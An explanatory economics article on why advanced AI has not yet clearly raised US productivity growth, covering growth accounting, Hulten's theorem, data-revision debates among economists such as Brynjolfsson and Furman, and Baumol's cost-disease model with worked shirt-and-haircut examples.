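# Why advanced AI has not yet clearly sped up economic growth, and the Baumol bottleneck explanation

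## What economic growth measures, and why AI's small effect is a puzzle

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, most of it comes from rising productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, and economists credit new technology with much of that rise over the long run. Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like the kind of technology that raises productivity. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet US productivity was growing at close to its historical average rate.

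Economists disagree about why AI has not yet clearly sped up growth. One explanation dates from 1967, when the American economist William Baumol argued that as some sectors become very efficient, spending shifts toward the sectors that do not, until the slow sectors largely determine how fast the whole economy grows. There are now half a dozen competing explanations, and comparing them requires a few concepts from economic statistics.

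### From GDP to total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice. A loaf sold to a shopper enters GDP, but the flour sold to the baker does not, because the loaf's price already includes it. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation.

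An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of hours worked.

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise for different reasons. A road crew that replaces its shovels with an excavator moves more earth per hour because it has a better machine. Economists call this capital deepening, which means more equipment, software or buildings per worker. If the crew then works out a better order in which to dig, the same people move more earth with the same machine. This is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth left over after counting growth in labor and capital.

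The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a release from the agency that publishes the official US figures, has the split for private businesses outside farming in 2025:

| US private nonfarm business, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.4% |
| Labor productivity | 2.2% |
| of which capital deepening | 0.9 points |
| of which changes in the workforce | 0.4 points |
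| of which TFP | 0.8 points |

Output grew 2.6% and hours 0.4%, so output per hour rose by about 2.2%. Capital per hour worked went up 2.3%. Capital accounts for somewhat under two-fifths of costs on these figures, and multiplying the two gives the 0.9 points for capital deepening. Shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce contributed another 0.4 points. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP. (The three parts add up to 2.1 and not 2.2 because of rounding.)

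Economists calculate TFP as a remainder rather than observing it directly. The Bureau describes it as the joint result of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources and other factors, so strong TFP growth does not necessarily reflect technological progress. AI can raise labor productivity with or without raising TFP. A company that buys servers and software to run AI models adds capital per worker, which can raise labor productivity, but TFP rises only if output increases by more than the extra capital would ordinarily account for.

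The productivity figures also cover less of the economy than GDP does. The Bureau leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and private households, so a state school or a nonprofit hospital counts toward GDP but not toward the headline productivity number.

### Why a sector's size matters

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much the whole economy gains when AI makes one industry much more productive. Charles Hulten (1978) showed that an economy's productivity growth is a weighted sum of its sectors' productivity growth. Each sector's weight is its sales divided by GDP, as Mukoyama explains in *Hulten's Theorem* (2021). If a sector with sales worth 5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the economy gains about 0.5%.

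Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, illustrate the reasoning with a productivity loss in computer chips. If the makers of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, become 5% less productive, circuits cost about 5% more, and buyers have to spend an extra $25 billion, or 5% of what they were already spending. A productivity gain does the reverse, freeing resources in proportion to what buyers were spending.

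In an economy with perfect competition, a sector's sales are enough to measure what a small improvement in that sector is worth to everybody, regardless of who buys the product, how long the supply chains are or how easily workers change jobs. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that this is because every user of a good places the same value on a little more of it.

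Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts spending on software at about 2% of the US economy. If AI made the production of software 10% more efficient, total output would rise by roughly 0.2%. A single improvement raises the level of output once, so the growth rate stays higher only if improvements continue.

Hulten's theorem is a first approximation that is accurate for small changes but becomes unreliable for large ones, because the weights themselves change. Oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after a series of supply shocks. Baqaee points out that a disruption of a given size did four times as much damage by 1980. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) calculate that allowing for the rising share almost triples the estimated harm from the oil shocks of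 the 1970s, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. They also compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's formula gives them equal weight, though a large loss of electricity would plainly be much worse.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar point in 2013, in a passage that Elliott and Jackson quote. He said that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy", although an economist who went by electricity's 4% share of the economy would conclude that losing 80% of the supply could reduce output by no more than about 3%. In the chip example, the estimated loss also rises when Elliott and Jackson shorten the time horizon. Before buyers can find other suppliers, a 5% shortage of circuits halts 5% of the production of all final goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the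 loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure.

In Baqaee and Farhi's model of the US economy, the shifting weights magnify harmful shocks to a sector and dampen helpful ones. If AI greatly improved an industry, GDP would therefore rise by less than the industry's present share suggests, because that share would shrink as the industry improved.

### Complements and substitutes

Whether the share shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. Coffee and paper filters, for example, are complements. If the price of filters halves, a household still brews about as many pots and buys about as many filters, so it spends about half as much on them and they take up a smaller share of its coffee budget.

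Butter and margarine are substitutes. If the price of margarine halves, enough shoppers may switch to it that they buy three times as much, which raises spending on margarine by half. When an item gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. At an elasticity of one, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so the share stays the same.

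Baqaee and Farhi, drawing on earlier studies, report that the elasticities of substitution between the inputs industries use are well below one, and sometimes very close to zero, over the few years of a business cycle. Substitution is easier between firms in the same industry. A bakery cannot replace missing electricity with more flour, but its customers can go to another bakery. The length of time studied also matters. Elliott and Jackson cite two studies of supply disruptions, one that found inputs to be complements over a quarter and another that found them to be weak substitutes over a year. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the size of this elasticity, that is, whether the things AI makes cheap complement other things or substitute for them.

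### The puzzle

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). In September, OpenAI, a rival company, had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

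The productivity figures for the same period look ordinary. US nonfarm business labor productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure, 3.6%, because it covers the third quarter alone at an annualized rate, meaning the growth that would result if that quarter's pace lasted a full year. The change over a full year is a safer guide because quarterly rates vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the annualized rate for the second quarter at 1.4%.

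The 2.1% rate is close to the average for private businesses since 1987, which is 2.0% a year. It is below the 2.7% a year that the same businesses averaged between 2000 and 2007, long before systems like Claude existed. AI may still have contributed, since growth might have been lower without it, and economists dispute how much of the recent growth it accounts for.

The number looks even more ordinary over a longer span. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. He measures income per person, which is related to the Bureau's output per hour but not the same. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years and is nearly twenty times higher after 150. Those years brought electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Yet apparently, as Jones writes, "none of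 these innovations changed the long-run growth rate". In slides for a February 2026 talk, he suggests a reading he calls pessimistic but possible, in which the great inventions kept growth from slowing down and AI is the latest of them, enough to hold the 2% for a while longer.

Computers set off the same argument four decades ago. The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line that Reed College's *Case of the Day* traces to the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987. His puzzle was in one respect more severe than the one about AI, because productivity growth had fallen. US labor productivity grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. TFP growth fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year, in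 a comparison that ends in 1994.

One explanation Triplett considered in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) was that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. This is Hulten's logic, and it also partly explains AI's small effect. Society spends very little on proving theorems, so even a complete transformation of mathematics would add almost nothing to this year's GDP. But the explanation is incomplete, because AI can also write and program. Mental work as a whole is a large part of the economy, about half of all inputs in one of Jones's illustrative calculations, so a technology that reached most of it should have a visible effect on total output.

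### Three separate questions

Debates about AI and growth often conflate three questions: why growth is not higher now, whether it will rise later, and how high it could eventually go.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If AI so far does only a small share of paid work, that would explain today's figures, but the share may grow. A later rise in growth may also be temporary. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 5% more productive, and the gain arrives over ten years. Growth is then about half a percentage point higher in each of those years and afterwards returns to its earlier rate. Growth would stay higher or keep climbing only if AI sped up the process of improvement itself, for example by automating research.

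Jones, for example, gives different answers to the three questions. He expects that tasks people still have to do will hold back growth for a long time, but he still thinks a large acceleration is distinctly possible. He writes in his slides, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He can therefore agree with the sceptics about the next decade while sharing the enthusiasts' view of the next century.

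The explanations address different questions. Some economists hold that AI is already raising US productivity and that this is visible in recent figures when they are read properly. Those who follow Baumol think the share of spending will shift from the sectors AI improves to slow-growing ones, which will hold down average growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the tasks machines cannot yet do are weak links that limit what all the others can produce. Another group expects large gains, but only after firms have reorganised their work around AI, as they did with electricity and computers. More sceptical economists think the gains are small because AI improves a modest share of tasks and saves a modest amount on each. AI may also provide considerable value that is not counted in GDP. Some researchers accept that bottlenecks restrain growth today but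 expect AI to clear them and growth then to accelerate sharply.

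## The view that AI is already raising US productivity

The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026 while companies were spending heavily on AI. The government first estimated annualized GDP growth at 3.4%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate and spending on software at 9.6%. A month later the government raised its GDP growth estimate to 4.3%, nearly twice the second quarter's rate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the change to consumer spending and to stronger business investment driven by the construction of AI facilities.

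These figures mostly measure what companies spent on AI, so they don't prove that it is making the economy more productive. A data center, a building full of servers that run AI models and other software, adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. Showing that AI is already raising productivity requires evidence about output per hour, and the economists who hold this view have some.

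### How AI spending enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumer spending, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other totals include goods made abroad.

Subtracting imports when calculating GDP matters a lot for AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that getting a modern rack of 72 AI chips up and running costs about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds pays for the rack, and the rest for land, buildings, power and cooling. If an American company imports the rack, investment rises by up to $4.5 million but imports rise by about $3 million, so GDP rises by at most about $1.5 million. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Taiwan and Korea make most of the chips, and plants in countries such as Mexico assemble many of the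 servers. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported by Axios (2026).

The most dramatic claims about AI and growth leave out imports. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy accept that the boost to demand was exceptional. But when they subtract technology imports, the contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 drops from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. They estimate that this category of spending, worth about 4% of GDP, accounted for around 20% of GDP growth over the first nine months of the year. That is a large share for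 its size, but consumer spending contributed more in every quarter.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use a broader measure in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add together software, data-center construction, power facilities and computing equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They scale this adjustment by the share of capital goods in trade because the trade figures also include consumer goods.

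| Quarter | Net contribution to annualized GDP growth | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | almost 0.3 points | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, second | 0.6 points | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, third | 0.2 points | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, fourth | 0.14 points | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026, first | 0.73 points | Soto and colleagues |

In the fourth quarter of 2025, spending in these categories added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting net imports of 0.61 points, and about 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting net imports of 0.45 points, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth.

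These estimates could be too high or too low. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so the Fed economists' total includes power lines for ordinary factories and leaves out the networking equipment inside data centers. Carpinelli and her colleagues note that official statistics may understate AI investment if companies record servers as running costs, or if Nvidia's profits on chips made abroad do not fully appear as American exports. The estimates can also overstate AI's contribution to growth, because they count data centers but do not subtract the projects that lose builders and money to them. Rainey reports that data centers crowded out home building, which shrank at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026.

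Once a data center opens, it also adds to GDP through the services it sells. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a rack like the one above, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. On that basis, Carpinelli and her colleagues expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. A household's chatbot subscription counts directly as consumption, but a carmaker's is an input, so it raises GDP only if it helps the carmaker get more out of its workers and machines, which is the gain at issue in the debate about productivity.

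### Brynjolfsson's take-off and Furman's half point

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, made the best-known case in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, which said the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". He started from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revision of the number of jobs the US added in 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Meanwhile, GDP seemed to be growing well, with forecasters tracking 3.7% growth for the fourth quarter (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

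The 181,000 jobs are only about 0.1% of US employment, so if output grew at a healthy pace, output per worker must have grown nearly as fast. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He interpreted the jump as a shift from a phase in which companies invest in a new technology to one in which they profit from it, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend.

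Revising employment down by about 403,000 jobs, out of roughly 160 million, raises estimated productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point if output stays the same. Most of the 2.7% came from output that the statistics already showed.

That month, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Furman, who had been sceptical too, changed his mind in March. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Furman compared the last quarter of 2019 with the last quarter of 2025, because measuring from one peak of the business cycle to the next removes much of the distortion from recessions. Productivity had grown 2.2% a year, faster than in any cycle since 1973 except the dotcom boom, though only average for the period since the Second World War. It was also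 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. Furman also cited the growing number of studies of individual businesses.

In July, Furman calculated that US productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026). He said AI had probably helped and might have contributed about half a percentage point in total.

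That is half a point over the whole period, not half a point a year. Growth of 2.1% a year for six and a half years adds up to about 14%, so on Furman's estimate AI accounts for around one-thirtieth of it. Even if all of AI's contribution came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would amount to only about 0.15 points a year. Furman is one of the most prominent economists to accept that AI is visible in the data, but he thinks its effect so far is small. He is more hopeful about the future, and expects AI to help lift productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, though not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

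### What the revisions did

Statisticians revise GDP and productivity figures for months after publishing them, and the revisions have been large enough to matter here.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, fourth quarter of 2025, annualized | 3.7% (forecast) | 0.2% |
| Productivity growth, fourth quarter of 2025, annualized | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Productivity growth, year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
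| Productivity growth, 2025 average over 2024 average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Productivity growth, second quarter of 2026, annualized | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Productivity growth, third quarter of 2026, annualized | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Productivity growth, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Brynjolfsson relied on GDP growth of 3.7%, but by November 2026 the official figure for that quarter was 0.2%, according to the chart that accompanies Brown's article. Productivity held up better, partly because the productivity figures leave out the government, much of which shut down for part of that quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity had grown 2.8% in the year to the fourth quarter. It later lowered this to 2.5%, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a copy of the release in the trade paper Used Car News.

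US productivity grew 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which is close to Brynjolfsson's number. Comparing the average for all of 2025 with the average for all of 2024 gives 2.1%. By this second measure, growth was slower than the year before, as CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* lists 3.0% for 2024.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the revisions. Growth of 2.1% is clearly above the 1.4% that Brynjolfsson gives for the previous decade, when growth was poor, but barely above the 2.0% that private businesses have averaged since 1987.

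More recent revisions have strengthened Brynjolfsson's case. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau raised its estimate of annualized productivity growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%, and its estimate for the year to that quarter from 2.1% to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month during the quarter, so the pattern Brynjolfsson described, solid output with little hiring, continued. But about half of the year's growth came in that quarter, and quarterly figures are volatile. Annualized growth was 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 (Fleming, *Q1 2026*) and 2.1% in the second.

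### Fewer hours or better technology

If the figures are right and American businesses are producing the same goods with fewer hours of work, AI is one possible reason. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives another, which is that companies can keep more staff than they need through a downturn and cut the extra hours afterwards. Output per hour then rises without any new technology. The paper reports that, compared with 2013–2019, growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed.

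This objection weakens Brynjolfsson's inference but doesn't refute it, because companies that automate work also produce the same output with fewer hours. The two explanations differ mainly in how long the gains should last. Companies can only shed spare hours once, so that boost should fade, while gains from AI should continue as more companies learn to use it.

### Running people and machines harder

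A restaurant serves more meals with the same cooks and stove on a busy night than on a quiet one. Its measured productivity rises, though nobody has learned to cook faster. Economists call this an increase in utilization, and it inflates both labor productivity and TFP.

Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, attributes most of the recent pickup in productivity growth to heavier use of capital that companies already owned, such as longer factory runs and fuller hotels. In his analysis, described by Axios, output per hour rose 2.5% over a year, compared with an average of 1.6% a year over two decades, while TFP changed little. His examples also include server racks and clusters of AI chips, so some of the heavier use may reflect demand for AI.

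The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that removes estimated changes in utilization. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, ordinary TFP grew 1.1% and the adjusted version fell 0.42%. Utilization rose by about 1.5%, which more than accounts for the growth in ordinary TFP.

In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites an earlier reading from this series. He writes that labor productivity grew just 0.2% over a year once the bank had removed the effect of running people and machines harder. The bank applies that adjustment to TFP, so the 0.2% is very probably growth in adjusted TFP. The distinction matters because labor productivity can grow well even when TFP does not grow.

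The adjusted series is also noisy. It shows growth at an annualized 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and declines of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The efficiency of American businesses presumably did not fall that much in six months. The series is therefore better evidence that no large technological surge had shown up by mid-2026 than that technology was getting worse.

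Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reaches a similar conclusion from his own calculations. He told Yicai that the gains in labor productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP growth turned negative in 2026. But in the official figures for 2025, TFP accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2% growth. His claim about 2026 fits the San Francisco figures for the second quarter, but he made it in July, before the strong third quarter.

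Weak TFP growth does not rule out a contribution from AI, since capital deepening can raise labor productivity by itself. But companies have to pay for that kind of gain, and it lasts only as long as they keep investing. If AI also lets businesses get more from the same labor and capital, which is the stronger claim, the effect should eventually show up in TFP. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, a 2026 letter from the San Francisco Fed, notes that observers recognised the 1990s productivity surge only when it was well under way, which is a reason for patience.

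### Whether the pickup came before generative AI

Furman's average begins at the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, had spread. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

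One reply is that AI predates ChatGPT. Daniel Rock, who has written with Brynjolfsson on the subject, thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, software that learns patterns from data to make predictions. He thinks generative AI is still too new to appear in economy-wide figures. A colleague of both men reports his view in the geekway newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

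Rock's answer preserves the claim that AI has raised productivity. But if the gains of the early 2020s came from older software, we can learn little from them about how systems like Claude are affecting the economy, which is what interests most people. The answer is also hard to test, because companies adopted the older tools gradually and alongside many other changes, including those caused by the pandemic.

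### Comparing industries

If AI is causing the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it the least. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, checks this by subtracting each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* explains the comparison.

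Syverson (2026) finds that sectors with more AI use tended to speed up more, but the relationship is statistically weak. Retail is the main exception. Its contribution rose strongly even though its use of AI is rather low. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation and makes it much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice", since retail is a large industry and its acceleration shows that a sector can speed up without heavy AI use.

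Other researchers find a similar association but doubt that it explains much. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) report that productivity has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Industries that adopted more AI grew faster, but adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution. Soto and his colleagues sort industries into three groups by AI exposure. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three have been fairly steady, with no clear break when generative AI arrived. Tedeschi likewise finds that the industries now using AI heavily were already ahead before the pandemic.

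That last finding seriously weakens the argument that fast growth in AI-intensive industries shows AI is raising productivity. Software companies and banks may have adopted AI early because they were already good at using new technology. Syverson partly addresses this by looking at changes in growth, but most of his later period came before generative AI was in wide use.

### Britain and the euro area

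Companies in other countries can use the same AI models, so a productivity gain that came from using AI should appear there too. Imas describes a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect from it on their employment or productivity over the past three years.

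A more encouraging study, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, covers more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimates that adopting AI raised a firm's labor productivity by 4% on average. Firms that adopt AI may have been better run to begin with, so the researchers matched European firms to comparable American ones to isolate the effect of adoption. In financially developed countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, 36% of firms had adopted AI. If adopters produced about a third of output, a 4% gain for each would raise productivity across the economy by roughly 1.3%, spread over several years. That is larger than Furman's estimate for the US but still hard to detect in national statistics.

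The US stands out more clearly for building data centers. Carpinelli and her colleagues report that, by most estimates, it has about half of the world's data-center capacity. Faster US growth could therefore come from building and running data centers, or from causes unrelated to AI, even if British and German companies used AI just as well as American ones.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has a formal bet on productivity growth with Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that recent inventions can match those of the past. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity in private businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. This looked ambitious when they made the bet, because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and to speed up discovery,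 though he warned that measured productivity might dip first while companies reorganised.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year this decade. By Furman's figures, productivity grew an average of 2.1% a year through mid-2026, so it needs to grow only about 1.2% a year for the rest of the decade to average 1.8%. Gordon will win only if growth falls back to roughly the pace of the 2010s.

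But the bet's terms do not mention AI. Brynjolfsson would win even if the growth came from fuller hotels, companies cutting spare hours after the pandemic, or the machine learning of the 2010s. Gordon could win even if AI was raising productivity, as long as growth elsewhere slowed enough to offset the gains.

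## The view that slow-growing sectors hold the economy back

If AI has added only a fraction of a percentage point to US growth, as Furman estimates, one reason may be that most of the economy consists of things AI has barely improved, such as hospital care, schooling and restaurant meals. Some economists think these sectors will hold growth down for decades, even if AI keeps advancing quickly. They build on Baumol's 1967 model, which he devised to explain the rising cost of running American cities.

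### Baumol's two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sorted economic activities into two groups. Output per hour keeps rising in progressive activities because of new machines, inventions and larger scale. In nonprogressive ones, it rises only now and then. He thought the difference came from the role of labor. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching, the teacher's time is much of what people pay for, so parents worry when a class grows to 50 pupils. The usual example is a string quartet, which still takes four players the same half hour to perform as it did two centuries ago.

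The model has one sector of each kind, and labor is the only cost. Output per worker grows at a steady rate in the progressive sector, such as a factory, and stays flat in the other, such as a school. Wages in the two sectors rise together over the long run because workers can change jobs, and a school that never matched the factory's raises would eventually run out of teachers.

Suppose wages rise 2% a year. Factory workers also produce 2% more each year, so the labor cost of each item stays the same. A teacher has as many pupils as before, so the cost of teaching each pupil rises 2% a year, without limit. Teaching gets more expensive because factories become more productive, even though schools are no less efficient than before.

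What happens next depends on how buyers respond to the higher price. If they buy much less, the slow activity shrinks and may survive only as a luxury or a hobby. Baumol's examples included fine handmade pottery, made-to-measure clothes and stately houses. But people may keep buying the slow service in the same proportion to factory goods, perhaps because they see it as a necessity, want more of it as they get richer, or have a government that pays for it. In that case the slow sector needs a growing share of the workforce, since the factory can supply its part with fewer and fewer people.

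This movement of workers slows growth in the whole economy because each year a smaller share of them work in sectors where productivity is rising. Baumol showed that if the total number of workers stays the same, growth approaches zero.

### Shirts and haircuts

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, each of whom can make one shirt or give one haircut a day. People always want shirts and haircuts in equal numbers, so at first 50 workers make shirts and 50 cut hair. Shirtmakers then become 10% more productive every year, while barbers never improve.

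| Year | Shirts per shirtmaker | Shirtmakers | Barbers | Daily output of each good | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 1 | 1.1 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 28 | 72 | 72 | 2.8% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 8 | 92 | 92 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 117 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.1% |

In the first year, output grows by almost 5%, the average of 10% and zero. To keep the numbers of shirts and haircuts equal, some shirtmakers have to become barbers. By year 10, a shirtmaker produces 2.6 shirts a day, so 28 people can make all the shirts and the other 72 cut hair. Growth has fallen to 2.8%, and by year 25 it is 0.8%, even though shirtmakers' productivity still rises by 10% a year.

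Output can at most double, because even if shirts took no labor, 100 barbers could give only 100 haircuts a day, twice the original 50.

Prices change along with jobs. A shirtmaker and a barber earn the same wage, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt at the start, 2.6 times as much after 10 years and nearly 11 times as much after 25. Haircuts take up half of all spending at the start, 72% after 10 years and 92% after 25.

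Baumol's general formula for the growth rate is *r* / (1 + *Ke*^*rt*), where *r* is productivity growth in the fast sector, *t* is time and *K* is the initial number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker. In the example, *K* is 1, and with yearly compounding the growth rate in year *t* is 10% / (1 + 1.1^*t*).

### When buyers can switch to the cheaper good

The example assumes that nobody will accept an extra shirt in place of a haircut, so their elasticity of substitution is zero. Live and recorded music are closer substitutes. If the elasticity between two goods is above one, spending and workers both move toward the fast sector. The economy's growth rate then rises toward that of the fast sector.

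In both cases, growth in a given year is roughly 10% multiplied by the fast good's share of spending. If spending starts out evenly divided, spending on the fast good relative to the slow one after *t* years is 1.1 raised to the power *t*(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity. Different elasticities then give very different futures:

| Elasticity | Growth in year 10 | Growth in year 25 | Most that output can ever grow |
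|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 4 times |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | no limit |
| 2 | 7.2% | 9.2% | no limit |

Baumol himself worked out the case of an elasticity of one. Both goods keep their shares of spending and workers, so growth doesn't slow, but the slow good becomes an ever smaller part of what people consume. He also conceded that live performance, his favourite example of a slow activity, had gained "close substitutes" in radio, records and television, whose productivity had risen spectacularly.

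### US industries since 1948

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the theory on US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Prices in technologically stagnant industries clearly rose relative to prices elsewhere, as Baumol predicted. But Americans partly economised on what had become expensive, so the output of those industries fell relative to the rest instead of staying in a fixed proportion to it, as shirts and haircuts do.

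Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, report that Nordhaus's estimates of the drag on productivity growth ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method. They make their own estimate for 63 industries between 1949 and 2019 by comparing actual productivity growth with what it would have been if each industry had kept the share of the economy it had around 1950.

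| US growth per year, 1949–2019 | Actual | With the industry shares of around 1950 | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 points |
| Labor productivity | 1.51% | 1.67% | 0.16 points |

(Their labor productivity figures are lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' because they adjust labor for workers' skills as well as counting hours.)

Without the shift toward slow-growing industries, which lowered TFP growth by a quarter of a point a year, TFP would have been 18% higher by 2019. But the drag did not grow steadily worse, as it would if the economy were heading for a standstill. For TFP, it peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s. In the 1950s and the 1970s, the changing mix of industries slightly raised labor productivity growth.

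These estimates are lower than Nordhaus's partly because they include recent decades, when the drag was weak. Nordhaus's method also exaggerates the drag. It compares growth under the early mix of industries with growth under the final one, but for most of the period the actual mix was somewhere in between.

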